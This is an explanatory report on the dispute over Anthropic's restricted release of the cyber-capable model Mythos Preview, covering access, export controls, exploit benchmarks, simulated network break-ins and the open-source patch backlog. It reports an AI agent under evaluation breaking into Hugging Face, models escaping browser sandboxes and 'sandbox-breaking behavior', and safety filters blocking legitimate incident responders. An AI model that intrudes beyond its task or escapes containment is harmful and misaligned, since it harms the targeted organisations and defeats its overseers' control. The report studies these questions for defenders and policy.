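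By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, thought the gradual release had not been particularly useful because the work was so easy to copy, but that it might set a precedent, according to The Decoder. Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, praised the intention but told MIT Technology Review he had doubts about "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Clark's defence was that the field would one day need examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that somebody had to create them.

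Several of the same people had already warned about an earlier model that went on to do little visible harm, so it is fair to ask them for more proof this time. That episode also shows that a developer achieves little by withholding a model that others can soon build.

The GPT-2 precedent is weak evidence about the danger of Mythos Preview. In 2019 OpenAI was guessing what people might do with fluent text, but in 2026 the maintainers of OpenBSD and Firefox were repairing flaws that Mythos Preview had found. The delay also had a clearer use in 2026, because a maintainer can fix a flaw before attackers learn of it, whereas nobody could make newspaper readers immune to fake news in nine months. The methods also differed. The forum post *Staged release* explains that in GPT-2's day "staged release" meant publishing a less powerful version before the full one, while Anthropic gave the full model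 to a small, selected group.

Another difference is that OpenAI eventually published all of GPT-2 for anyone to download, while Anthropic still keeps the unrestricted version of its model from the public.

### Defenders without the model

A second complaint is that Anthropic left out people whose expertise was needed. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier and Lie (2026) argue that language models do best on software that resembles their training material, such as browsers, Linux and popular open-source projects. Glasswing's first partners make that kind of software. Industrial control systems, medical devices and regional banking software are less familiar to the model, so it probably finds fewer flaws in them on its own. But an attacker who knows such systems well could supply the missing expertise, while the engineers who defend them had no access to the model. Schneier and Lie conclude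 that fifty companies cannot replace the expertise of the whole research community.

Access can also depend on nationality. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) describes the order that caused the June shutdown. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own non-citizen staff. It lifted the controls on 30 June. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. A hospital in Europe that relied on either model for its defence would have lost access overnight, with no say in the decision.

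The clearest case of safeguards on public models locking out a defender came in July 2026, when an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with leading commercial models. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an intruder. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and finished in hours work that would usually take days. Running it on their own computers also kept the stolen passwords in the log away from any outside company, an advantage that ORF Middle East stresses. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI (2026) revealed that the intrusion had come from an evaluation of its own models.

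*Secure Everything*, by the pseudonymous writer xlr8harder, argues that attackers will bypass any controls and that "Defenders are the ones who hit the guardrails." That overstates the attackers' success, since the Russian-speaking group that sought an unreleased Claude model never got it. Hugging Face itself advised companies to keep a capable model of their own ready, but added that the incident was no argument against safeguards. In SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, Diana Kelley, the security chief of Noma Security, attributes the problem to the lack of a verification process for people investigating a break-in. Anthropic has offered one since October, but applications can take days, so a company needs to apply before anyone attacks it.

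Most defenders also benefit from Mythos without having access to it. When Microsoft or Mozilla fixes a flaw, every customer who installs the patch is safer. Organisations with unusual or custom-built software gain less, because no partner will check it for them. Anthropic partly addressed this by widening access in June and October. Volunteer maintainers have a different problem. Stenberg was already spending hours a day on AI-written reports in the spring, and a volunteer in that position needs help sorting reports and fixing bugs more than another way to find bugs.

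The complaint about exclusion is also hard to reconcile with the charge of hype, though Schneier and Lie make both in one essay. If cheaper public models can do nearly everything that Mythos Preview does, a small firm loses very little by not having it. If the firm does lose something important, attackers would presumably want it too. A critic who makes both arguments has to show that the model would help defenders a great deal and attackers hardly at all.

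### Many defenders searching at once

Joshua Saxe argues in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity* that attackers who can already break into most networks gain little from more zero-days. Saxe has had a long career in computer security, and reports that whenever an employer tested its own defences, the testers got in "to an alarming degree". If a shortage of zero-days had been holding attackers back, Saxe reasons, AI would have caused a surge in breaches by now, and defenders would have noticed at least part of it. Defenders have far more work than they can do, and AI might eventually give every human security engineer a hundred agents that find and fix bugs, spot bad settings and help people to correct them.

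Nobody yet knows how to turn a model into reliable defensive labour on that scale. Saxe thinks the quickest way to learn is to let as many different people as possible try, from engineers in thousands of companies to hobbyists and graduate students. An earlier generation of academics did the founding work on fuzzing, which is automated testing with random input. Saxe also cites the US government's attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s, and later, similar fears about Metasploit, a toolkit for launching known exploits, and Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with attack tools. Each time the advocates of openness won, and Saxe believes they were right.

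Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) favours open models and tools. It argues that Anthropic's results came from combining a model with a great deal of computing power and software that steers the model through the search for flaws. Others can build comparable systems around smaller models, it says, so attackers will have them anyway, and open tools would let defenders keep up. Hugging Face has an interest in this conclusion because its business depends on open models. Anthropic has an interest too, since it benefits if people value a model that only it can supply.

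The absence of a surge in breaches, which Saxe cites, does not show what attackers would do with the unrestricted model, because almost nobody outside Project Glasswing had it. Any surge would have had to come from people using weaker models, so its absence is some evidence that those models did not transform attacks. Google's monthly count of zero-day exploits also rose in 2026, which counts against Saxe's argument.

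The historical cases also differ from Mythos Preview. Metasploit mostly packages exploits that people have already written, and a fuzzer finds crashes that a specialist must then work out how to exploit. Mythos Preview can go from source code to a working exploit by itself. Encryption is even less similar, because people use it mainly for protection.

Repair is the harder problem for Saxe's argument. A thousand teams searching the Linux code will find many of the same flaws and send their reports to the same few maintainers, who were already behind in May. Parallel search makes much more sense for private code, because a company that scans its own software can also fix it. Anthropic seems to accept this, since Claude Security offers such scans, though customers can't steer the model.

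### Claims that outsiders cannot check

Saxe wants developers to use evidence to decide when to lock down a model, but most of the evidence about Mythos Preview came from Anthropic. Schneier and Lie call what the company published "a highlight reel" and want to know how often the model reported a flaw that was not there. The contractors' check of its severity ratings does not give the false-alarm rate of its unfiltered output. Independent researchers have found that similar models can catch nearly every real bug and still report plausible but nonexistent ones in correct code. If Mythos Preview did the same, skilled people would have to sort its findings, and it would be much less useful to a novice.

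Newport would "almost entirely discount" AI companies' claims until others can verify them. Withholding the model makes that harder, because Anthropic uses its claims to justify a restriction that keeps most people from testing them. Published patches and hashes let outsiders check individual flaws afterwards, but not how often the model fails.

Still, a few independent teams with full access could measure how often the model raises false alarms without a general release. Schneier and Lie ask for something similar: independent audits, mandatory publication of overall performance figures, and funded access for academic and civil-society researchers. They write that this openness does not necessarily mean making the model widely available. Their objection is to the secrecy around the restricted model, and a developer could address it without selling the model to everyone.

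### Releasing the model with safeguards

Anthropic itself took a middle course with Fable 5 in June. The Decoder notes that the industry had settled on this approach after GPT-2, relying on testing before a release and safeguards after it.

Supporters of a guarded release can point out that most customers want such a model for work unrelated to breaking into computers. The payments company Stripe used Fable 5 to make a change throughout 50 million lines of code in a day, which would have taken a team more than two months by hand. Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. They also kept Fable from making any progress on a set of test attacks, although nobody in those tests tried to evade the safeguards. If the safeguards work, withholding the whole model denies many people a large benefit to prevent misuse by a few.

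That 5 per cent is an average over all customers, most of whom do no security work. A security engineer could trigger the classifiers in almost every session, and Anthropic admits that it tuned them to catch some harmless requests. A guarded release therefore helps programmers and analysts much more than it helps the defenders who complained of being excluded. Saxe lists sending cyber requests to a weaker model among the measures that hold defenders back.

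The speed of the change gave sceptics another argument. Axios pointed out that in less than three months, Anthropic had gone from regarding no existing safeguards as sufficient to releasing a public version. The dates alone don't show whether the safeguards improved that quickly or the company lowered its standard under commercial pressure.

### The facts in dispute

Part of the disagreement is about who has the right to decide, and no measurement will resolve that. The rest depends on facts:

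1. How much could Mythos Preview do that attackers could not already do with models on sale? The charge of hype requires the answer to be "little", for building exploits as well as for finding flaws.
2. Does a shortage of exploits hold attackers back? Saxe thinks not. Anthropic's case requires at least some dangerous groups to have the targets and the organisation but lack the exploits.
3. When more people search for flaws, do maintainers repair more of them, or does the queue only grow?
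4. How much less safe is an organisation without the model, once it has installed the patches that came out of Project Glasswing?
5. How soon will someone else offer an equally capable model without restrictions? Other groups had copied GPT-2 within six months.
6. Can classifiers and vetting keep out determined attackers and still let through people in the position of Hugging Face's investigators?

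## How far the model exceeded what attackers already had

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, any paying customer could already use Claude Opus 4.6 or OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and by mid-May OpenAI was also selling GPT-5.5. Researchers have since compared Mythos Preview with all three. Mythos Preview was far better than Opus 4.6 at turning a known flaw into an exploit, and clearly better than GPT-5.5 on some targets. How much better it was at finding flaws is still uncertain, because most of the evidence compares searches with very different budgets.

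### Exploits in Firefox

Critics and supporters both cite Mythos Preview's 181 Firefox exploits, which come from a test that Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes. Opus 4.6 had already found ways to crash Firefox 147, and Anthropic sorted those crashes into 50 groups. The researchers gave Mythos Preview all 50 groups and a copy of the browser's JavaScript engine, and asked it to read a secret and copy it to another directory, which a web page's code should never be able to do. The model made five attempts from each group, or 250 in all. It built a working exploit in 181 attempts and gained partial control in 29 more. Opus 4.6 had built two working exploits.

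As Marcus objected, the engine ran without its sandbox, so none of these exploits would have taken over a Firefox user's computer. Mythos Preview also didn't have to find the flaws, and almost all its successes used the same two. The model looked beyond whichever group of crashes it started from and chose the two flaws that were easiest to exploit.

The 181 exploits therefore measure how reliably the model succeeds, and are weak evidence of how many different flaws it can use. Anthropic repeated the test without the two most-used flaws, and Mythos Preview still beat the older models. Across both versions of the test, it exploited four distinct flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit one, and only occasionally. That is a much smaller gap than 181 exploits against two, but reliability is still valuable to an attacker, who may get only one chance before a target notices.

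A smaller Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did better when the two best flaws were removed. After reading some of its transcripts, Anthropic suspects that Sonnet identified those two as promising, got stuck trying to exploit them, and never explored the others properly. If so, a model can identify which flaws to attack long before it can exploit them.

### A browser engine with its defences on

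In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) answered part of the objection about missing defences. They tested nine models on 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' programs in Chrome and Edge. They left V8's normal defences on, including an internal sandbox that walls off the memory holding a page's data. Google offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for any of these flaws, which gives some idea of how hard they are to exploit.

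Each model received a description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it, as an attacker working from a published update would. It had three attempts of up to 300 turns, each with one round of reasoning and then one action. Lee and Brumley divided the work into 16 steps, from running the faulty line of code to arbitrary code execution. Software checked each step with fresh random values, so a model could not pass by claiming success or by reusing an address it had seen.

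The table gives the number of flaws, out of 41, on which a model reached each stage in at least one of its three attempts.

| | Triggered the flaw | Gained control inside the sandbox | Got past the sandbox | Arbitrary code execution | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | $30 |
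| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28 |

The public models could often trigger a flaw and sometimes gain a foothold inside the sandbox, but only GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's own programming tool, fully exploited any. Lee and Brumley report that it exploited one flaw, while Cheng and colleagues, describing the public leaderboard a week later, count two. Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution in 18 of the 21 cases where it got past the sandbox. Anthropic usually quotes 21 full successes because it also counts a second set of runs, in which the software sent the model reminders, for example to keep going if it stopped early.

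Higher spending does not seem to explain Mythos Preview's better results, although it cost about seven times as much per attempt as Opus 4.7. Based on the paper's average costs, all the runs of the eight public models together cost roughly $46,000 and produced one full exploit. Mythos Preview's main runs cost about $25,000 and produced exploits for 18 flaws, or about $1,400 per flaw. The public models also tended to stop making progress before they had used all their turns.

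Memory is another possible explanation, since all 41 flaws were public and some had published exploits. Lee examined several attempts by hand. In one, Mythos Preview used a plan that Lee and the author of the original exploit had once discussed privately and dismissed as too complicated. Lee knew of no public description of it. The model went further in this case than the experts had thought practical, though it may have remembered useful material in other cases.

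Full success in this test is like taking control of one browser tab. A real attacker would still have to escape the browser's outer compartment to reach the rest of the computer.

### Nearly 900 flaws in three kinds of software

V8 is a single target, and a model might happen to be good at it. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) used 898 real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs such as video and encryption libraries, 185 in V8, and 193 in the core of Linux. University researchers designed the test, and staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google helped with access and some of the runs.

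The model received the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggered it. It then had two hours to run code with privileges it should not have had and use them to fetch a secret. Another AI system read the record of the attempt to check that the model had used the intended flaw and not an easier one nearby. Wang and colleagues switched off the usual defences for the main test, then switched them on and had each model retry the flaws it had exploited.

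| | Intended flaw exploited (of 898) | Secret fetched through any flaw | Intended flaw exploited with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 157 | 226 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 210 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 65 | 3 |
| Opus 4.6 | 15 | 36 | 0 |

Mythos Preview exploited about ten times as many flaws as Opus 4.6. Giving Opus 4.6 six hours instead of two helped little, because it made almost all its progress in the first 30 minutes and then stayed at about 15 exploits. Mythos Preview was still adding exploits well after the second hour.

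The sceptics' best evidence comes from GPT-5.5. An attacker can use any flaw that works, and when any flaw counted, GPT-5.5 succeeded 210 times and Mythos Preview 226 times. GPT-5.5 also produced more exploits for the Linux kernel, 22 to 12. Cheng and colleagues write that Mythos Preview outperformed every other model on the benchmark, which is true of the total but not of the Linux kernel part.

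Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 grows once the defences are on, mostly because of the browser engine, where Mythos Preview kept 17 of its 38 exploits and GPT-5.5 kept 3 of 27. This fits Lee and Brumley's finding that GPT-5.5 rarely gets past V8's sandbox. In Linux, GPT-5.5 stayed ahead by 8 to 3. Which model was more dangerous in May therefore depended on what the attacker wanted to break into. Both were well ahead of anything a customer could have used in early April.

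The comparison has some weaknesses. Anthropic ran the trials of its own two models. Wang and colleagues write that Mythos Preview had an additional file of instructions, while Cheng and colleagues write that all models had identical prompts. Each model made only one attempt at each flaw. Counting successes out of all 898 flaws also understates every model's success rate, because many of the flaws can't give an attacker control. The benchmark's designers later estimated that 60 to 70 per cent can, which would mean Mythos Preview's 157 successes amount to a rate of about a quarter.

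These figures are also for GPT-5.5 without the safety filters that apply to ordinary customers. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's default filters back on and used the standard prompts, the filters blocked every attempt at an exploit. An attacker in May therefore had access to something close to Mythos Preview only if they could get around those filters.

### Simulated break-ins

An exploit is one step in an intrusion. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, tests the whole sequence on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model or person attempts a multi-step attack. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates a human expert would need 20 hours to complete.

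AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to take over the network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. This gap is smaller than the one in the exploit tests. The older model could already do much of the exploring and password collecting that an intrusion involves.

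AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version took over "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, that difference could easily be chance. The newer version also completed AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. That range imitates a site with industrial equipment, and no other model had finished it.

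AISI started the model inside both networks, which nobody was defending. It ran no tools to detect the model and did not penalise it for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it has access, but that the tests cannot show how it would do against a well-defended one. Outside testers whose results appear in Anthropic's system card reached a similar conclusion. An early version of the model completed their simulated attack on a company, which would have taken an expert more than ten hours, but it found no new way out of a properly configured and fully updated sandbox.

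AISI also estimates the length of task that a model can finish four times out of five, measured by how long a human expert would need. In February 2026, it calculated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both far exceeded that trend. AISI can't tell by how much, because its longest task takes a person 12 hours, only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

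### Epoch AI's combined index

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines about fifteen tests into a single score for each model, using a method that can compare models even if they were not all run on the same tests. The best models' scores have risen along a roughly straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of this trend, meaning that a model with its score would have been expected around November 2026 if progress had continued at the earlier pace. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

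Both numbers are rough. Epoch AI's 90 per cent intervals put Mythos Preview between 3 and 13 months ahead of the trend, and GPT-5.5 between 1 and 5 months ahead. Because the intervals overlap, the index alone does not prove that Mythos Preview was further ahead than GPT-5.5, although it probably was.

The index doesn't add independent evidence to the tests already described, since much of Mythos Preview's lead in it comes from ExploitBench, ExploitGym and AISI's ranges. But it helps explain why knowledgeable people disagreed in the spring. Some had compared GPT-5.5 with the early version of Mythos Preview, which was about equally good, rather than the stronger one that Glasswing partners received. Others had used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum, so the results couldn't show which was stronger. Newport's comparison of 83.1 with 66.6 per cent came from one of these tests.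 Epoch AI thinks that unclear task descriptions made a perfect score on it impossible, and that it could essentially no longer distinguish strong models by the time Mythos Preview was tested on it.

Newport's description of Mythos Preview as incremental progress is therefore hard to defend for exploits, where the model made seven months of progress at once. But nearly all the tests in the index start from a known flaw or a deliberately vulnerable system, so they measure the search for unknown flaws only indirectly, if at all.

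### Searching for unknown flaws

Models on sale before April were already good at finding flaws. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them as highly severe, equal to almost a fifth of the highly severe flaws it fixed in 2025. In their account of Mythos Preview, Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that they found serious flaws with Opus 4.6 almost everywhere they looked, and they advise companies without access to Mythos to begin searching with public models.

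The security company AISLE, whose test Schneier, LeCun and Newport rely on, took several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview and reported that even some small open-weight models could recognise them. But AISLE gave those models the relevant code, and recognising a flaw in a passage that somebody has picked out is much easier than finding it in a whole codebase. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, the small units of code that make it up, and ten of them contain serious flaws. A model that recognises all ten but raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of the rest will produce about 500 false reports. It would still get a perfect score on a test that used only the ten flawed functions. Anthropic also needed a thousand runs to search OpenBSD because it did not know where to look.

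AISLE's result still matters because Anthropic also split the search into smaller parts. Its software had Mythos Preview rank the files by how likely they were to contain interesting flaws, then assigned each copy of the model to one file, starting with the most promising. Someone could build a similar system around a cheap model and use a better model or automated tests to filter out false alarms. AISLE showed that small models could do one part of that job. To show that they could replace Mythos Preview, it would have to run the whole search with them and count the results, including the mistakes.

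One full search by Mythos Preview weakened Anthropic's case. The model examined curl, whose code is among the most thoroughly examined in the world, and the project's maintainers received its findings. Epoch AI counted one low-severity vulnerability and four false alarms. Stenberg, curl's lead developer, saw no evidence that the model found more problems, or more advanced ones, than the tools the project had used before.

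Those earlier tools included several AI scanners, so Mythos Preview was searching code from which other models had already helped remove the easier flaws. There may have been almost nothing left to find, or Mythos Preview may have missed serious flaws. Running a later, stronger model on the same version of curl would help show which, because any serious flaw it found would be one that Mythos Preview had missed. Either way, curl is a single project, and Mythos Preview found old flaws in other software that people and automated tools had also examined for years.

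### More flaws, or more money

Epoch AI counted the serious software flaws published by 21 large organisations and found 142 per cent more in April than in an average month of 2025, and 262 per cent more in May. If Mythos Preview caused most of that rise, it must have been very good at finding flaws.

But spending on searches rose at the same time. Anthropic's credits paid for Glasswing partners' searches, and OpenAI was paying for a similar programme called Daybreak. A company that runs three times as many searches may well find three times as many flaws without a better model. The same doubt applies to Mozilla's results. Mozilla repaired 271 flaws found with Mythos Preview and 22 found with Opus 4.6, but the two searches may have differed in length, cost and the amount of code covered.

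The partners' own reports don't establish how far the model exceeded what attackers already had. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks found 75 flaws, when it usually finds five to ten a month. But the company used models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, and it had good reason to look harder than usual.

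Anthropic has run one test that gave each model the same number of attempts. Each model got one run at each of roughly 7,000 points where outside data enters about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated testing service. Anthropic graded the worst crash the model could cause in each run on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 caused 150 to 175 crashes at the lowest level and about 100 at the next. Mythos Preview caused 595 at those two levels, more than twice as many. At the highest level, complete control, Opus 4.6 had none and Mythos Preview had ten, all in fully updated software.

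This is the most informative comparison of how well the two models search for flaws, and it shows a much smaller gap than the exploit figures do. Each model had the same number of runs, but the spending may have differed. In ExploitBench, a run of Mythos Preview cost several times as much as one of Opus 4.7. If the gap with Opus 4.6 was similar here, a defender or attacker with a fixed budget might have caused as many minor crashes with the older model. Spending more on Opus 4.6 would have been less likely to produce the ten complete takeovers.

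Xiao and colleagues found the same pattern in their Windows tests, where Opus 4.8 came close to Mythos Preview at triggering patched flaws but built no exploits.

Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws may lie mostly in the quality of its reports, which have fewer false alarms and better identify which flaws matter. It credits this partly to the model's skill with exploits, since a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. Companies that used the model gave mixed accounts. Palo Alto Networks had a false-alarm rate of about 30 per cent across the models it tried, which fell as it gave them more information about its products. XBOW, a company that uses AI to test clients' defences, called Mythos Preview extremely powerful for reading source code but less so for checking exploits, and said it sometimes overstated the practical importance of what it found. All the companies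 got better results when experienced researchers guided the model.

Lee Klarich, Palo Alto Networks' chief product officer, doubts that the need for expertise will slow attackers down as much, because they already understand how attacks work. His reasoning applies much more to skilled groups than to novices.

The uncertainty about how much better Mythos Preview is at finding flaws hardly matters for many attackers. Those who work from published patches already know roughly where the flaw is and need only an exploit, and Mythos Preview's lead is best established in writing exploits. To use a zero-day, an attacker must both find the flaw and write the exploit. In April, public models could often find flaws, and a criminal group could have collected unknown ones with Opus 4.6 if it got past the safeguards. The group would then have needed a human expert to turn most of them into anything useful.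 If Mythos Preview had been generally released, it would have done part of that expert's work.

### The models of late 2026

Anthropic's later models have followed the same pattern. Mythos 5 was only modestly better than Mythos Preview. Epoch AI reports that on CyScenarioBench, a set of complete attack scenarios from the security company Irregular, Mythos 5 succeeded in 36.7 per cent of runs, compared with 29.2 per cent for Mythos Preview and 16.6 per cent for Opus 4.8.

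Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic put on general sale during the summer, showed a clearer difference between finding flaws and exploiting them. SecurityWeek reports that in the OSS-Fuzz test it found flaws at nearly the same rate as Mythos 5 but was far behind at exploiting them. Anthropic says this is partly because it deliberately avoided training Opus 5 on offensive tasks. That complicates the company's explanation from April, when it said that Mythos Preview's skill at exploits had simply followed from better coding and reasoning. Either better coding and reasoning are not enough by themselves, or Opus 5 had not improved enough at them for the skill to appear.

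In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 did at least as well as Mythos 5 across its cybersecurity tests, and substantially better than Opus 5 on ExploitBench, ExploitGym, OSS-Fuzz and the Firefox test. By then, a public model had nearly caught up in finding flaws but still lagged in exploiting them.

The newest figures on finding flaws are in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 per cent of 1,829 published flaws, and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, rediscovered 81.3 per cent, so Opus 5.5 missed nearly twice as large a share. Both scores may overstate how well the models find unknown flaws, because published flaws are much easier for a model to find, especially if it read about them in training.

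Two other results suggest that the best model still finds flaws that others miss. A security firm that Anthropic does not name reported that one in six of the flaws Mythos 5.2 found had been missed by all the other leading models it tested. At least one of those models had found each of the rest. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled the results of Mythos 5.1 in Firefox, even though each round of repairs had left fewer and subtler flaws. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that finding flaws had stopped depending on the model by April. But Grinstead was comparing separate campaigns and may not have held spending equal.

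### What would settle the question

A good test of how well models find flaws would use code that none of them had seen in training, such as private software from companies willing to take part. Each model would get the same budget and the same software to steer its search, and the researchers would repeat the test with small and large budgets. Reviewers who did not know which model had written a report would decide whether the flaw was real and how serious it was. The researchers would then count the different serious flaws each model found per $10,000 and the false reports a person had to read.

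The critics would be right about searching if Opus 4.6 found 80 or 90 per cent as many serious flaws as Mythos Preview for the same money. Project Glasswing's results would then owe more to its budget than to its model. Anthropic would be right if Opus 4.6 found a third as many, or if it stopped finding serious flaws while Mythos Preview kept finding them. That last outcome would matter more to a patient attacker, because no amount of money spent on Opus 4.6 would have found the same flaws.

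Mythos Preview outperformed Opus 4.6 at exploits in tests by several groups, but in all of them the target did not change and nobody responded to the attack. AISI plans to build test networks with active monitoring and people or tools that respond to an intrusion. Groups of skilled and unskilled testers could attack such a network, some with a Mythos-class model and some with the best public one. Comparing how often testers with each model got in, and how often the defenders caught them, would give a better estimate than any benchmark score of how much a general release would have helped attackers.

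## Whether flaws are repaired before attackers find them

Maintainers need to hear about a flaw before the model goes on sale because repairing a flaw takes longer than exploiting it. But early reporting prevents attacks only if maintainers repair the flaws in time and attackers would otherwise have found them.

### Whether attackers would find the same flaws

In 2004 the security engineer Eric Rescorla asked whether finding security holes was a good idea. If software contains a vast number of flaws and two people searching separately rarely find the same one, then a flaw that a defender reports is probably one that no attacker would have found. Repairing it prevents almost no attacks, and the published patch shows attackers how to break into machines that haven't installed it. Rescorla found little evidence in the public record that years of searching had used up the supply of flaws.

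Arora, Nandkumar and Telang supported part of this argument in 2006, when they found that attacks became more frequent in the short run after someone disclosed a flaw or released a patch. In 2008, Arora, Telang and Xu gave a reason to disclose flaws anyway, which is that a software company bears only part of the loss when attackers harm its customers, so it will patch too slowly unless someone threatens to publish the flaw.

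In 2017 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, studied records of more than 200 zero-day exploits. The flaws stayed out of public view for an average of 6.9 years, and outsiders rediscovered about 5.7 per cent of a given collection within a year. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) cite the study in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* when describing the market before language models, when the owner of a zero-day could expect it to remain valuable for years.

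Whether reporting a flaw does more good than harm depends partly on how likely attackers are to find it on their own. Suppose that probability is p, and attackers who found the flaw would do damage Z before anyone could respond. If a defender reports it first, attackers learn of it from the patch and do damage N to people who haven't updated. Reporting reduces the expected damage if p × Z is greater than N. If Z is $1 million and N is $100,000, p has to exceed 10 per cent. At RAND's rate of 5.7 per cent a year, p would still be below that after one year.

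When both sides use the same model, p can be much higher. One run in about a thousand found the OpenBSD flaw. If each run independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding it, an attacker who makes n runs finds it with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is about 10 per cent for 100 runs, 63 per cent for 1,000 and 95 per cent for 3,000. At the price Anthropic paid, 3,000 runs would cost less than $60,000. One success is a poor basis for estimating the chance per run, but on these numbers a well-funded attacker with Mythos Preview would probably have found the flaw, which people had missed for 27 years.

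Different models also find many of the same flaws. In the security firm's comparison of Mythos 5.2 with other leading models, at least one of the others had found five of every six flaws that Mythos 5.2 found. TechRadar's *Anthropic claims Mythos has found over ten thousand major security vulnerabilities* cites a paper in which public models such as GPT-5.5 rediscovered, under controlled conditions, some of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found.

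There is also some evidence from real projects. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger of reports that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them. The ledger listed only 202 flaws as fixed. If the 18 were among them, about 9 per cent of the fixed flaws had been patched before Anthropic reported them. That is already above RAND's yearly figure, although the project was only five months old. But this count covers only flaws that defenders fixed, and leaves out any that attackers found and did not patch.

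Rescorla was probably right that defenders can't find every flaw. Mozilla's engineers were still finding more flaws in Firefox with each new version of Mythos. But defenders gain a lot by repairing the flaws that attackers' models would find first, and Anthropic's findings are the best available list of those. Attackers are likely to find any unrepaired flaw on that list once they have a comparable model.

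### The open-source backlog in May

By 22 May, Anthropic had run Mythos Preview over more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model reported 23,019 suspected flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Anthropic published how far the work on those serious flaws had got:

| High or critical flaws, 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Suspected by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
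| Real | 1,587 |
| Real, and confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Anthropic had sent 1,129 findings to maintainers without the check, at the maintainers' request. The 530 include 175 of these, which only the model had rated as serious.

If the unchecked reports were accurate as often as the checked ones, the model had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws in open-source code, and maintainers had patched about 2 per cent of them.

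Most of the delay came before maintainers were told about a flaw. About 4,450 suspected flaws were waiting for someone to check them, and 827 confirmed ones were waiting for Anthropic to report them. Only 455 had been reported to maintainers and were still unpatched. Checking was slow because one of six outside security firms, or occasionally Anthropic's own staff, had to reproduce each flaw, reassess its severity, look for an existing fix and write a detailed report. Anthropic had flaws checked this way because maintainers were already receiving many worthless AI-written reports.

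Faster checking would have moved much of the queue to the maintainers, and some of them had already asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. A flaw is just as dangerous while its maintainer doesn't know about it, but a maintainer who can fix five flaws a month gains little from receiving fifty, and has to read all fifty to find the worst five. Each report also starts a countdown to publication of the flaw.

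Pesoli and colleagues describe the problem with a formula for the cost of a repaired flaw:

cost per repaired flaw = (G + V + R + T) ÷ (N × s)

The cost of repairing flaws found by a model includes running the model, checking its reports, preparing patches and tests, and the maintainers' own review and release work. In an invented example, a search costs $10,000 and produces 100 suspected flaws, of which 90 are real. Checking takes four hours for each suspected flaw and repair takes ten hours for each real one, at $100 an hour. The total is $140,000, or about $1,560 per repaired flaw. Making the search free would lower that by only 7 per cent. With costs like these, a cheaper model can produce far more reports without making repairs much cheaper.

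Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches: most reports were less than 90 days old, some maintainers had probably fixed flaws without announcing it, and the reports were adding work to an already overloaded system. It also said a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That average is too optimistic as a forecast because it can include only flaws that already had a patch.

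### The count by autumn

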